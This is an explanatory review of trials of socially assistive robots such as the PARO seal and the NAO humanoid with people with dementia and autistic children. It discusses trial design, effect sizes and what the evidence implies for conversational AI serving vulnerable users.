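# Lessons from Socially Assistive Robotics for AI Systems Serving Vulnerable Users

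## Socially assistive robots and how their effects are measured

A socially assistive robot helps a person through social interaction, not through physical work on the body. Examples include a robotic seal that people with dementia hold and stroke, and a small humanoid that practises taking turns with an autistic child. Researchers have tested such robots for two decades, mainly with autistic children, people with dementia and older adults. Many people in these groups can now also talk to conversational AI, which is software that holds open-ended conversations by text or voice and is usually built on a large language model. The robot trials offer evidence about how that software might affect them, but only by analogy. How useful the analogy is depends on what the robots did, which humans were helping, and what the researchers measured.

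*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) placed the new field where two others overlap. Assistive robotics had until then largely meant machines that physically help people with physical disabilities. Socially interactive robotics produced machines that engage people for the sake of the interaction itself. A socially assistive robot interacts with people to help them make "measurable progress in convalescence, rehabilitation, learning". The paper's model case was stroke recovery. In one well-regarded therapy, the therapist never moves the patient's weak arm, and only reminds and coaches the patient to keep using it, which a robot could also do.

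Feil-Seifer and Matarić also asked why anyone should build a robot that never has to touch people when a computer or handheld device might do. They thought that a physical body helps to hold attention, but they left open whether the extra attention leads to better outcomes.

Physically assistive robots are a separate class from socially assistive ones. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) lists machines that feed, dress or move people, along with prosthetic limbs and exoskeletons. Robots in this class do physical work for the user, which excludes the robotic seal, although people hold and stroke it. Telepresence robots are not socially assistive either, because the user's social partner is the distant human whose face and voice the robot carries. Researchers use the label "socially assistive" more loosely than these definitions suggest. The 70 studies reviewed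 under that label in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) included feeding arms, telepresence devices, and robot receptionists and waiters.

### The main robots

PARO, a robotic baby harp seal, is the oldest of the well-known socially assistive robots and predates the definition of the term. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), began work on animal-like therapy robots in 1993. According to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019), PARO's eighth version went on sale in Japan in 2005, and the US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a Class II medical device in 2009. Class II is the middle of three risk classes, and this classification does not show that the therapy works. PARO weighs 2.7 kg and has touch sensors under its artificial fur. Japan Spotlight's *Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"* (2007)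 also lists sensors for light, sound, posture and temperature, and software that learns names. PARO moves and makes seal sounds but does not speak.

NAO is a knee-high humanoid with arms, legs and a voice, and much of the research on autism uses it. Pepper is a larger humanoid on a wheeled base, with a tablet on its chest. Kaspar, from the University of Hertfordshire, is a child-sized, doll-like robot with a deliberately simple face, built for work with autistic children. *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism* (2024) points out that Kaspar's limited stock of responses adds to the therapist's effort in a session. Jibo sits on a table and has a torso, a head and a screen for a face, but no limbs. ElliQ, also a tabletop device, pairs a moving, lamp-like head with a tablet. Intuition Robotics designed it for older adults who live alone, and it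 starts conversations on its own.

### Who controls the robot

Two trials that use the same NAO robot can test quite different things, depending on whether software or a person chooses the robot's next move. In a "Wizard of Oz" trial, a hidden person operates the robot while the user believes that it acts by itself. Researchers then don't have to build software that understands a child, but the method is expensive because every session needs an extra member of staff. Clabaugh and Matarić (2019), in *Escaping Oz*, consider it unworkable where people need support for months or years, as in special education or in the homes of ageing people. It is still common, however. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes most robot therapies for the mental health of neurodivergent children as remotely operated.

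*How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes supervised autonomy for robots used in autism therapy. The therapist sets a goal, such as a round of imitation. Cameras and depth sensors track the child's gaze, face and movements, and the software selects the robot's next action. The therapist can override that action before the robot carries it out, and the robot can ask the therapist for help when it cannot interpret what the child is doing. The team regarded full autonomy as unrealistic and undesirable. The software will sometimes choose an unsuitable action, and with a vulnerable child every action has to suit the therapy and the child's current state.

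A fully autonomous robot does its own sensing and chooses its own actions, but it need not be very intelligent. Maure and Bruno count a robot as fully autonomous even if it follows a handwritten script, so long as no human steps in. One robot in their sample registered only whether the user had answered, not what the user said. They classed 68.6% of their 70 studies as fully autonomous, though they had searched for papers that mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, which skews the sample. The same share of the studies lasted a single session. Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) complain that researchers mostly picture autonomous robots without asking how much autonomy a given use needs.

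A trial with a hidden operator is weak evidence of how a product will perform when people use it unsupervised, because the operator supplies abilities that the product may lack. If a child mumbles half a sentence and looks away, the operator can understand it, wait, and pick a fitting reply. An autonomous product has to do all of that with software. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 hidden-operator experiments from 2001 to 2011 and found that 72.2% used the operator to process speech. Most of the experimenters (90.7%) restricted what the operator could make the robot do, but only 11% restricted what the operator could recognise, so in the rest the robot in effect had human understanding. Only 3.7% reported how often the operator made mistakes. Some critics describe such sessions as contact between two humans through a robot.

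These experiments can still show how people respond to a particular body and set of behaviours when the understanding behind them is good. Esteban and colleagues narrowed the gap by having their operator mimic the behaviour they planned to automate.

People may still be supervised when they use an autonomous robot. PARO needs no operator, but in care homes a therapist, carer or staff member often sits beside the resident, introduces the robot and guides the session. Any benefit may come partly from this facilitator.

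### How the robots are meant to help

PARO, a robotic seal used in dementia care, is meant to help through touch. It is modeled on animal therapy, which *Therapeutic Seal Robot* (Shibata, 2016) credits with improving mood and motivation, lowering stress and increasing conversation between people. Live animals can cause allergic reactions, bites and infections, and many institutions forbid them. A robotic animal is supposed to provide the same benefits without these problems. Holding and stroking it should calm a distressed person and requires no speech or memory, which matters when both are failing. Enjoying the robot together may also give residents and staff something to talk about.

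The argument for using robots with autistic people rests on predictability. A human face and voice vary constantly, whereas a robot can repeat the same simple gesture twenty times in the same way. Catania, Spitale and Garzotto (2021), in *Conversational Agents in Therapeutic Interventions for Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, cite research in which people experience such interaction as predictable and safer than talking with other humans. Esteban and colleagues taught imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. Their sessions used discrete trial training, an established method that breaks a skill into small steps and drills each one. The robot raises an arm and says "Do like me!", the child copies it or receives a prompt, and a reward follows. Over time the therapist fades out the prompts. The least secure part of the argument is transfer,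 which means that the child also uses the practised skills with people when the robot is absent.

One use of these robots is daily company for older adults who live alone. A robot that greets its owner, asks about the night's sleep and suggests a walk or a call to a daughter might reduce loneliness and help keep up healthy habits. *Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2011) lists companionship, along with supervision, coaching and motivation, among the parts of one-to-one care that the field aims to automate. This use resembles a consumer chatbot more closely than the other two do, because there is usually no facilitator present. Few randomised trials have tested it. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) covers 34 reports of randomised trials from 17 countries, and only two came from homes or other community settings.

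### Cognitively vulnerable users

A cognitively vulnerable user is a person whose age, disability or illness limits their ability to understand, judge or refuse what a system does. This includes young children and many people with dementia or an intellectual disability. The autistic children in Kim and Jeon's trials were between 3 and 12 years old, so their age made them vulnerable regardless of their diagnosis. A diagnosis alone is weak evidence of vulnerability. Catania and colleagues use the term neurodevelopmental disorder to cover intellectual disability, autism, attention-deficit disorder and specific learning disorders, but an adult with dyslexia may judge a chatbot as well as anyone. Most older people who live alone are not cognitively vulnerable, although some will become so while they own the device.

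The ability to decide also varies with the decision. A woman with moderate dementia can tell a nurse whether she wants the robotic seal on her lap, because it is in front of her and she can push it away. The same afternoon, she may be unable to decide whether a talking device should record her and send the recordings to a company, because she would have to keep several facts in mind, imagine the consequences and weigh them. Her ability may differ again the next morning, when she is rested. For this reason, the law in many countries assesses capacity one decision at a time.

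### How to read a trial

People with dementia have good and bad months, and children develop with or without a robot. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the robot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by assigning people to treatment or comparison groups at random, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

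Randomising individuals is hard in a nursing home, because residents share a lounge and a robotic seal on one person's lap affects the neighbours. Researchers then run a cluster trial, which randomises whole sites. Ten of Kim and Jeon's 34 reports describe cluster trials. These trials provide less statistical information per resident, because residents of one home share staff and routines and so resemble each other. If ten homes with 30 residents each take part, and the correlation between residents of the same home is 0.05, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45. The 300 residents therefore provide about as much information as 122 people randomised individually.

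The comparison group determines what a trial can show. If that group receives usual care, any difference reflects the whole intervention, including the visits from a friendly facilitator. An active control provides similar time and attention without the component being tested. It might be a reading session of equal length, or a PARO robotic seal with its power off. Comparison with the switched-off seal isolates what movement and sound add to a soft object, and a benefit is much harder to show than in a comparison with usual care.

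Participants and staff can see who is using a robot, so researchers can't hide the treatment from them as a drug trial does with a placebo. Researchers can sometimes use blinded assessors, who score the outcome without knowing which group a person was in. For example, a stranger can test a child in a room with no robot. The assessment isn't blinded if a parent or nurse who watched the sessions, and may have hoped for success, fills in the questionnaire.

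Engagement is attention and response to the robot, such as looking, talking or time spent. Esteban and colleagues, for instance, defined eye contact as the number of times the child looked at the upper part of the robot. This is a sensible measure of interest in the robot but weak evidence about eye contact with people. Feil-Seifer and Matarić warned in 2005 that a robot may appeal to its user and still achieve nothing measurable in rehabilitation.

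Trials use different scales, so reviewers convert their results to an effect size: the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose that after ten weeks the robot group averages 40 points on an agitation scale, the control group averages 45, and the standard deviation is 10. Then

d = (45 − 40) / 10 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the robot group are calmer than the average person in the control group. Small trials tend to exaggerate d slightly. Hedges' g corrects for this, and with 20 people in total it reduces 0.5 to 0.48. Kim and Jeon follow the common convention of calling 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. This is only a rough guide, because the effect size doesn't show whether five points on the scale means one fewer outburst a day or no change that a nurse would notice.

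Every such figure is uncertain, and its confidence interval is the range of average effects compatible with the data. With 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 0.5 runs from about zero to about 1.0, so the trial is compatible with both no effect and a large one. Trials of that size are typical; the median in Kim and Jeon's review was 62 people.

When reviewers pool several trials, the prediction interval matters as well as the confidence interval. The true effect may differ between a quiet care home with trained staff and a crowded one without them. The confidence interval describes the average effect across such places, and it narrows as trials accumulate. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new setting is expected to fall. It includes the differences between places, which remain however many trials are pooled. A manager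 considering a robot for one care home needs the prediction interval, which can include zero or even harmful effects when the average effect is clearly positive.

Finally, reviewers grade their certainty in each pooled result. The GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs of selective publication, and indirectness, which means that the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in question. Kim and Jeon marked down all seven of their outcomes for risk of bias, partly because researchers cannot blind participants to a robot. A low rating means that further research could well change the estimate, not that the effect is small. Because indirectness lowers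 certainty, a result from robotic seals in nursing homes is weaker evidence about a talking app than about the seals themselves.

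## Robot animals for people with dementia

At least half the people in nursing homes in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have dementia, and more than half of those also have behavioural or psychological symptoms. Some are agitated and pace, shout or hit out, while others are apathetic and show little interest in their surroundings. Doctors often turn first to psychotropic drugs. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) points out that these drugs have known side effects and uncertain benefits. Robot animals are one alternative.

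The PARO seal has no task. When someone strokes it or talks to it, it blinks, tilts its head, moves its flippers and squeals. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of socially assistive devices, its software includes a simple model of emotion, with states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness. Its gestures and sounds gradually become more affectionate with use, according to Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. It cannot crawl, so it stays on the lap or table where someone puts it.

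If PARO works the way an animal does, its responses should matter. *Social robots in advanced dementia* (Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues, 2015) summarises research in which animals calmed agitated people with dementia and increased smiling and eye contact, and in which people talked more to a real animal than to a stuffed one. An apathetic person who rarely starts anything might stroke a seal that has just turned its head, and the seal's next movement would reward the stroke. But some care homes also use doll therapy, in which a person with dementia holds and looks after a doll that does not respond. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* mentions this comparison between pet robots and dolls. A soft seal without electronics should do nearly as well as PARO if PARO works the way a doll does.

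### The switched-off seal

Moyle and colleagues tested this by giving some nursing homes a PARO with its robotic functions disabled. They randomised 28 homes in south-east Queensland, with 415 residents diagnosed with dementia. Nine homes (138 residents) received the working robot, ten (140) received the switched-off one, and nine (137) continued usual care. The residents were about 85 years old on average, and more than half lived in secure dementia units.

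On three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed the resident the seal with a short scripted introduction, left them to do as they liked with it, and collected it 15 minutes later. No one encouraged the interaction, whereas a facilitator had done so in all earlier PARO studies, according to Moyle and colleagues. Residents averaged 25.8 of the 30 planned sessions with PARO and 24.1 with the switched-off seal.

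In weeks 1, 5 and 10, assistants filmed each resident for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it. Coders timed how long the resident looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. The scores were the changes from before the session to during it, so they measured only the immediate effect. Nursing staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a questionnaire about the resident's behaviour over the previous two weeks, scored from 14 to 70. An improvement on the questionnaire would suggest that residents were calmer between sessions too.

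The table gives the adjusted differences after ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers favour the group named first, except on the staff questionnaire, where negative numbers do. Residents in usual care had no seal to look at or talk to, so two rows have only one comparison.

| Outcome | PARO against switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
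|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | – | – |
| Talking to the seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | – | – |
| Pleasure (video) | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
| Reduction in agitation (video) | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |
| Agitation (staff questionnaire) | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) |

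Residents looked at the working PARO seal much more than at the switched-off one (d = 0.61) and talked somewhat more with the working seal present (d = 0.29), but it did not clearly improve their mood or agitation by comparison. Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased pleasure (d = 0.20) and slightly reduced agitation in the video recordings (d = 0.12), but the staff questionnaire showed no difference. Residents were no more likely to use the working seal than the switched-off one to engage with other people, although they had few chances to do so because they had their sessions alone.

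Most robot trials have no switched-off version, but Moyle and colleagues compared PARO with both usual care and a switched-off PARO. Compared with usual care, PARO reduced agitation on the videos by 3.33 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and the switched-off seal reduced it by 2.05 points. Without the switched-off comparison, readers would naturally have credited the robot with the whole reduction. About 60% of PARO's apparent benefit appeared without any robotics, and may have come from a soft object to hold, the assistant's visit, or a change in the afternoon's routine. The sensors, motors and software account for the remaining 1.28 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

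Only the direct comparison between PARO and the toy seal tests what the robotics add. PARO clearly beat usual care and the toy did not, but this does not show that PARO is better than the toy, because two results can differ very little even if only one is statistically significant.

The trial also does not prove that the two seals are equally good. The confidence interval for agitation extends to 4.21 points in PARO's favour, which is more than PARO's measured advantage over usual care. Most of the estimated gain in pleasure (0.79 of 1.12 points) came with the robotics, though this could also be chance. The robotics might help a little with mood or agitation, but the largest PARO trial did not establish that they do. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a review of robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, describes another comparison with a toy, a study of 30 residents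 with dementia in which people talked more to PARO than to a stuffed lion.

Moyle and colleagues also analysed each week separately. In week 1, residents showed clearly more pleasure with the working seal than with the switched-off one (5.51 points, d = 0.59). The difference fell to 1.62 points in week 5 and 1.20 in week 10, and was not distinguishable from zero in either week. Moyle and colleagues suspect a novelty effect. The difference in looking did not fade in the same way; d was 0.59, 0.60 and 0.68 in the three weeks.

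Anger was higher with PARO than in usual care in week 1 (1.00 point, d = 0.20) and week 5 (1.14 points, d = 0.26). In week 5 it was also higher than with the switched-off seal (1.00 point, d = 0.22), but by week 10 the differences were no longer clear. The researchers reviewed the videos and found that some residents were annoyed that the seal had interrupted what they were doing, that other residents kept handling it, or that somebody took it away, but they weren't angry at the seal itself. A small group of residents probably produced most of the increase, but Moyle and colleagues accept that anger may be an adverse effect of PARO.

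By week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended, the benefits had gone. The only significant difference in mood or agitation was a greater fall in pleasure in the switched-off group than in usual care (d = −0.25). Scores on the staff questionnaire favoured PARO over usual care by 3.95 points, but the confidence interval included zero (−8.13 to 0.23). The questionnaire data are also weak because many staff left the forms blank or incomplete, and the paper reports average changes for only 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled gaps with each resident's last available score, which can hide real changes.

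Armbands that recorded movement in the same trial gave a result more favourable to the robotics. *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, a 2018 report on these data, found that after ten weeks the PARO group's night-time steps and daytime physical activity had fallen more than those of the switched-off group. Sleep did not improve. These measurements are useful because they did not depend on an observer's expectations about robots, but their meaning is unclear. Fewer steps could mean that restless pacing had decreased or that frail people were sitting still for longer.

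### Whether engagement is enough

Engagement is arguably worthwhile in itself. A person with advanced dementia will not recover, but a pleasant fifteen minutes has value even if it does not lower an agitation score. Moyle and colleagues report that residents were otherwise most likely to be sitting, walking aimlessly, lying down or asleep. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* (Bradley, Shanker and colleagues, 2023) connects meaningful engagement with person-centred care, which values both the activity and what it means to the person doing it.

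This is a good reason to give the seal to someone who enjoys it. But looking at an object is poor evidence of enjoyment, because people also look at things that puzzle or alarm them, and a moving, squealing object attracts attention however they feel about it. In the Australian trial, the working seal lost most of its advantage in pleasure but kept its full advantage in how much people looked at it. If looking were a reliable sign of enjoyment, both advantages should have declined. Talking is better evidence because the coders counted positive talk, but the difference in talking was small.

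People with advanced dementia may feel more pleasure than their faces show, so the videos may understate it. Staff who know the resident could look for other signs, such as whether the person reaches for the seal or pushes it away. Moyle and colleagues also timed residents' behavioural engagement with the seal and found no clear difference between the working and switched-off versions (6.34 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 13.45).

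A care home can reasonably offer PARO as an activity and judge it by whether each resident seems to like it. It would have to compare PARO with other activities, such as music or a visitor. If the home wants to treat agitation, the fact that residents look at PARO for longer does not show that the treatment is working. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a soft toy may be enough when money is short. They also advise homes to use PARO while staff are busy elsewhere, and never as a replacement for staff time.

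### Trials against usual care

Several trials found larger benefits than Moyle's did, but most compared the robot only with usual care. In Norway, Jøranson and colleagues randomised ten nursing home units with 60 residents. In the intervention units, trained local nurses led 30-minute group sessions with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks, while the other units continued as usual. Kim and Jeon report an effect on agitation at follow-up of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 11.0). They list this figure under another trial's name, but it appears to come from Jøranson's trial, the only one they describe as using that rating scale. The interval barely excludes zero, and residents in the PARO groups also gained an hour a week of company with a nurse and each other.

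Bradley and colleagues describe another analysis of nurse-led PARO groups, this one on quality of life. Among people with severe dementia, those in the PARO group had a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication than the control group. Because nurses led the sessions, it is hard to know how much the seal contributed to these results.

In the United States, Petersen and colleagues randomised 61 residents of five secure dementia units to PARO or the standard activity programme for 12 weeks. Inoue and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that PARO can reduce stress, anxiety and the need for psychotropic and pain medication. Pulse rates also fell in the PARO group compared with the control group. Medication is a useful outcome to measure because it matters to residents and is recorded in writing, but it depends on the judgement of staff, who may decide differently about a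 dose if they know that a resident has been spending time with PARO.

The measured benefit of a robot animal can depend on who does the rating. In a pilot trial, *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia and Chronic Pain*, Pu and colleagues (2020) randomised 43 residents of three Australian care homes to usual care or to 30 minutes alone with PARO, five days a week for six weeks. Researchers who watched the sessions saw less pain behaviour in the PARO group, which also took less as-needed medication. But staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression showed no significant difference, according to the review *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*. The relief may have lasted only as long as the session, or the researchers may have seen less pain because they expected to.

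*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) tested Joy for All cats and dogs, which are cheaper than PARO, at about £5,000. The trial randomly assigned four care homes in Cornwall to receive one cat and one dog each, to use however staff thought best, and four to continue as usual. After four months, the average score on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a scale of symptoms such as delusions, anxiety and apathy, had fallen from 19.19 to 9.62 in the homes with robots and risen from 16.64 to 19.41 in the control homes. Kim and Jeon calculate an effect size of 1.05, the largest among the trials they pooled for such symptoms.

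There are reasons to doubt that the pets caused a change of that size. The care staff who scored the symptoms knew whether their home had the robots. Bradwell and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the ratings, and that earlier PARO research had the same problem. The follow-up also took place in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By then, 15 of the 41 participants in the robot homes had died, compared with 5 of the 42 in the control homes. Enquiries with staff suggested that the deaths were unrelated to the robots, but the pandemic had disrupted care, and the analysis covers only the 63 survivors.

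The statistical analysis is also weak. Bradwell and colleagues compared residents with a Mann-Whitney test and describe no adjustment for similarities between residents of the same home. In Moyle's trial, the correlation within homes on the staff agitation questionnaire was 0.068. With the same correlation and an average of about eight residents per home, Bradwell's 63 residents would provide about as much information as 43 people randomised individually. The correlation could well be higher in Cornwall, because the same few staff members rated everyone in a home. The total symptom score improved sharply, but there was no significant difference in agitation, challenging behaviour or communication.

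Bradwell and colleagues also conclude that the pets had no novelty effect over eight months. They base this on staff interviews and diaries, but the diaries covered only about a quarter of the days in the first four months and stopped after that. Nobody scored residents' symptoms again at eight months. The diaries do usefully show how residents ordinarily used the pets. Interactions lasted 3.9 hours on average, far longer than Moyle's 15-minute sessions, so short sessions may underestimate what a robot can do when it is always available.

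Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida has since tried robotic cats and dogs with about 100 inpatients who had mild to moderate dementia. According to the hospital, half received a pet and the rest received standard care. HealthDay's *Robotic pets help dementia patients recover and return home* (2026) reports that the patients with pets had shorter stays and were more likely to return to their own homes. Length of stay is a more concrete outcome than a mood rating. But the control group received no soft toy or extra visits, so this trial, like the others that used usual care as the comparison, can't show whether the robotics made the difference.

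### Trials against therapy and human company

Valentí Soler and colleagues ran a stricter trial at a dementia centre in Madrid. The control group received the same therapy from the same therapists as the robot groups, so the robot was the only planned difference. The researchers randomised living units within each level of dementia severity, and blinded raters assessed the residents. Sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, twice a week for three months. The robots wore vests with pockets for the flash cards, combs and other objects the therapists used in the exercises.

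In the first year, 101 nursing home residents had therapy with PARO, with the humanoid robot NAO, or without a robot. Apathy improved in both robot groups. The average score on an apathy scale fell from 48.40 to 44.74 with PARO, while it rose from 43.21 to 44.42 in the control group (p = 0.049). But irritability increased with PARO, and delusions increased with NAO. The following year, the team compared PARO, a trained dog and ordinary therapy among 110 residents, and the improvement in apathy did not recur. Quality of life got slightly worse with PARO (scores rose on a scale where higher is worse), while it improved in the control group. Irritability rose again with PARO, though the groups had already differed in irritability before the sessions began.

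Valentí Soler and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons and warn that some significant results may be false positives. They describe the changes on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory as random and minimal, which applies equally to the harmful and helpful changes. Still, if PARO had a large effect on apathy beyond that of good therapy, that effect should have appeared in both years.

Two older, smaller trials also used activities as the comparison. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, reports in a table that nine people with PARO had more pleasure and better quality of life than nine in a reading group. The other trial compared 17 people using PARO with 17 doing crafts, watching films or playing bingo, and found no main effect on quality of life and only slight decreases in depression and loneliness.

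PARO briefly did better than human company in one hospital study. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, studied patients with dementia, delirium or both. Forty-five patients had two one-hour visits with PARO, and 42 had the same time with a research assistant. Both groups began with agitation scores a little above 9. After 20 minutes the average was 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the assistant (p = 0.004), but the difference was not significant for the rest of the hour. Pain scores were also lower with PARO at 20 and 60 minutes on the first day. The benefits did not persist on the second day.

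This is better evidence of a calming effect than another comparison with usual care would be, because attention alone cannot easily explain it. But the effect was brief, and a research assistant who asks questions may be a demanding companion for someone who is frightened and confused. The trial did not include a switched-off seal, which would also ask no questions, so it cannot show whether the seal had to be switched on to have this effect.

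Bradwell and colleagues describe a similar study of Joy for All pets in 160 hospitalised older adults. Half kept a robotic pet throughout their stay, and half had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with pets had less delirium and loneliness and fewer falls, but there was no significant effect on cognition or depression. It is unclear how many patients had dementia. The groups also differed in how much company was available, because patients could reach for a pet at any hour but saw the student only during visits.

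### More sessions, and what they cost

Inoue and colleagues tested whether residents of six group homes for people with dementia in Japan would benefit more from PARO if they had more time with it. Staff put the seal on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and told residents it was there. They helped people reach it but did not otherwise encourage them to play. After a month, the researchers analysed results for 85 residents, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-times-weekly group.

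The burden of caring that staff reported fell by 3.29 points more in the homes with three sessions (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The difference in residents' symptoms, 1.98 points in favour of more sessions, was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 4.10). Inoue and colleagues call the improvement in symptoms clinically meaningful and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample. The pandemic stopped the trial well short of its target of 147 people. A larger sample might have confirmed the improvement or shown that there was none.

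The trial's design also limits what the fall in burden can show. The researchers included no group without PARO because they thought earlier studies had already shown that it worked, so the trial can compare two schedules but cannot show that either is better than no robot. The homes differed from the start, with average burden scores of 9.49 in the once-weekly group and 5.81 in the other. Care workers supplied the ratings, and they almost certainly knew how often they were putting out the seal. Takanori Shibata, who developed PARO, co-wrote the paper but took no part in choosing sites or in collecting or analysing data.

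*The cost-effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal, to reduce agitation* (Mervin, Moyle and colleagues, 2018) reports costs for the earlier Australian trial. PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal cost $37.26 more. The extra cost per one-point reduction in agitation on the staff questionnaire was $13.01 for PARO and $12.85 for the switched-off seal.

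These prices are less exact than they look. They are based on PARO reducing agitation by 3.9 points and the toy by 2.9, but Mervin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in agitation between any of the groups. If the true effect is zero, a price per point is meaningless. Mervin's team concludes that both seals are good value compared with group activities and sensory therapies, for which other researchers have estimated much higher costs. The firmer finding is that the toy cost $13.21 less per resident and did not do measurably worse.

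### Residents who disliked the robots

Some people want nothing to do with a robot animal, and they are easy to miss in average results. At the end of Bradwell's trial, staff reported that 54 of 81 residents had interacted with the pets. They thought that 46 of these had benefited, seven had been unaffected and one had been worse off. The resulting figure of 85% with a positive experience excludes the residents who never interacted with the pets. Some of those had died or had little opportunity, and others were not interested. The diaries contain 17 mentions of limited interest and nine of dislike, and staff also described jealousy and possessiveness over the shared animals. The staff interviews include four mentions of infantilising residents.

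Other trials excluded such people before they could affect the results. Valentí Soler and colleagues left out anyone who was afraid of the robot or dog. Inoue and colleagues asked staff which residents disliked animals or soft toys, watched how the others reacted when PARO first appeared, and excluded those who showed aversion. This screening was considerate, and a care home should do the same. But Inoue and colleagues' report of no harm therefore applies only to people who had already tolerated the seal.

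A resident's first reaction may not last. In *Using a therapeutic companion robot for dementia symptoms in long-term care*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2019) examined videos of five residents from the Australian trial and found that responses varied widely, both between residents and in the same resident at different times. They recommend that staff keep reassessing each resident.

The evidence conflicts on who is likely to benefit. Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, looked for predictors of benefit among the residents who had received PARO in the Australian trial. According to Bradley and colleagues' summary, people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more, and the researchers recommended PARO only for people with low to moderate agitation. In Cornwall, however, the residents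 who interacted with the pets had much more severe dementia than those who did not, with average scores of 33.46 and 14.73 on a 54-point scale.

The two studies measured different things, and a person can interact with a pet without improving. Staff in Cornwall may also have given the pets mainly to the most impaired residents, particularly once the pandemic restricted sharing. Jones and colleagues used only the PARO group, so they could not tell whether less agitated people respond better to the robot or would have done better with the switched-off seal too. If their finding is right, PARO is least likely to help the residents whose agitation most needs treatment.

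## Robots in therapy for autistic children

Unlike PARO, which has no task, robots for autistic children usually teach something, and a trial can test whether the child learned it. Most of these robots teach basic social skills.

Predictability is one argument for a robot teacher. DREAM's *Manual of best practice in robot enhanced therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (2019), from a five-year European research project, adds that autistic children often have trouble with social cues but are good at understanding cues from objects. A small humanoid robot combines the two, since it can point, nod and wave like a person but is otherwise a simple object. It can also repeat an exercise long after a human teacher would be tired or frustrated.

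Many autistic children find robots very interesting. In *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026), four children with significant autism-related difficulties made eye contact with a robot more often and for longer than with their human instructor, and all four preferred the robot's sessions, but the sample is too small to show how common this is. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a trial in which Zheng and colleagues tested joint-attention games using the NAO robot with 20 toddlers. The toddlers' performance improved in some respects and worsened in others, and the team concluded that such systems may not suit every young autistic child.

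DREAM expects interest in the robot to make children more motivated, so that they learn faster and need less of a therapist's time. It also expects them to use what they learn with people later. The project's own clinical trial tested the first expectation.

### One session, step by step

The European Commission funded DREAM (Development of Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders) from 2014 to 2019. The clinic version used the NAO robot with the kind of supervised software that Esteban and colleagues described. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) explains how the sessions worked.

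In an imitation exercise, the child sits at a table facing the robot NAO, which waves, says "Do as I do!" and waits. Cameras follow the child's movements, and software checks whether they match the robot's. If they do, NAO says "Well done!", and if they don't, it says "Try again!" After three failed attempts, a therapist at the side of the table prompts the child. A second therapist sits behind the child, monitors how the software interprets each response, and adjusts the robot's reaction if necessary.

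The child's starting level depends on an initial assessment, and the child moves up a level after reaching the maximum score. In imitation tasks, the child first copies an action with an object, such as pushing a toy car, then a familiar gesture, such as waving goodbye, and finally a meaningless hand position.

The joint-attention exercises use pictures on a touchscreen between the child and the robot. At the easiest level, NAO looks at one picture, points to it and says "Look!" At the next level it looks and points without speaking, and at the hardest it only looks. The child succeeds by looking at the same picture.

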